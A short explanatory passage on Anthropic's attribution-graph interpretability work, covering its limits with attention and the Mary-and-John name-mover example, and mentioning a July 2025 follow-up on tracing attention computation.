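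Anthropic's researchers reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the published examples were chosen from the successes. Because the graphs hold attention fixed, they also don't show why a head attended to one word rather than another. In the sentence about Mary and John, such a graph could trace "Mary" through the Name Movers to the answer but would not show how the S-Inhibition heads directed the Name Movers to "Mary". *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, a follow-up from July 2025, also estimates which pairs of features caused a head to attend where it did.
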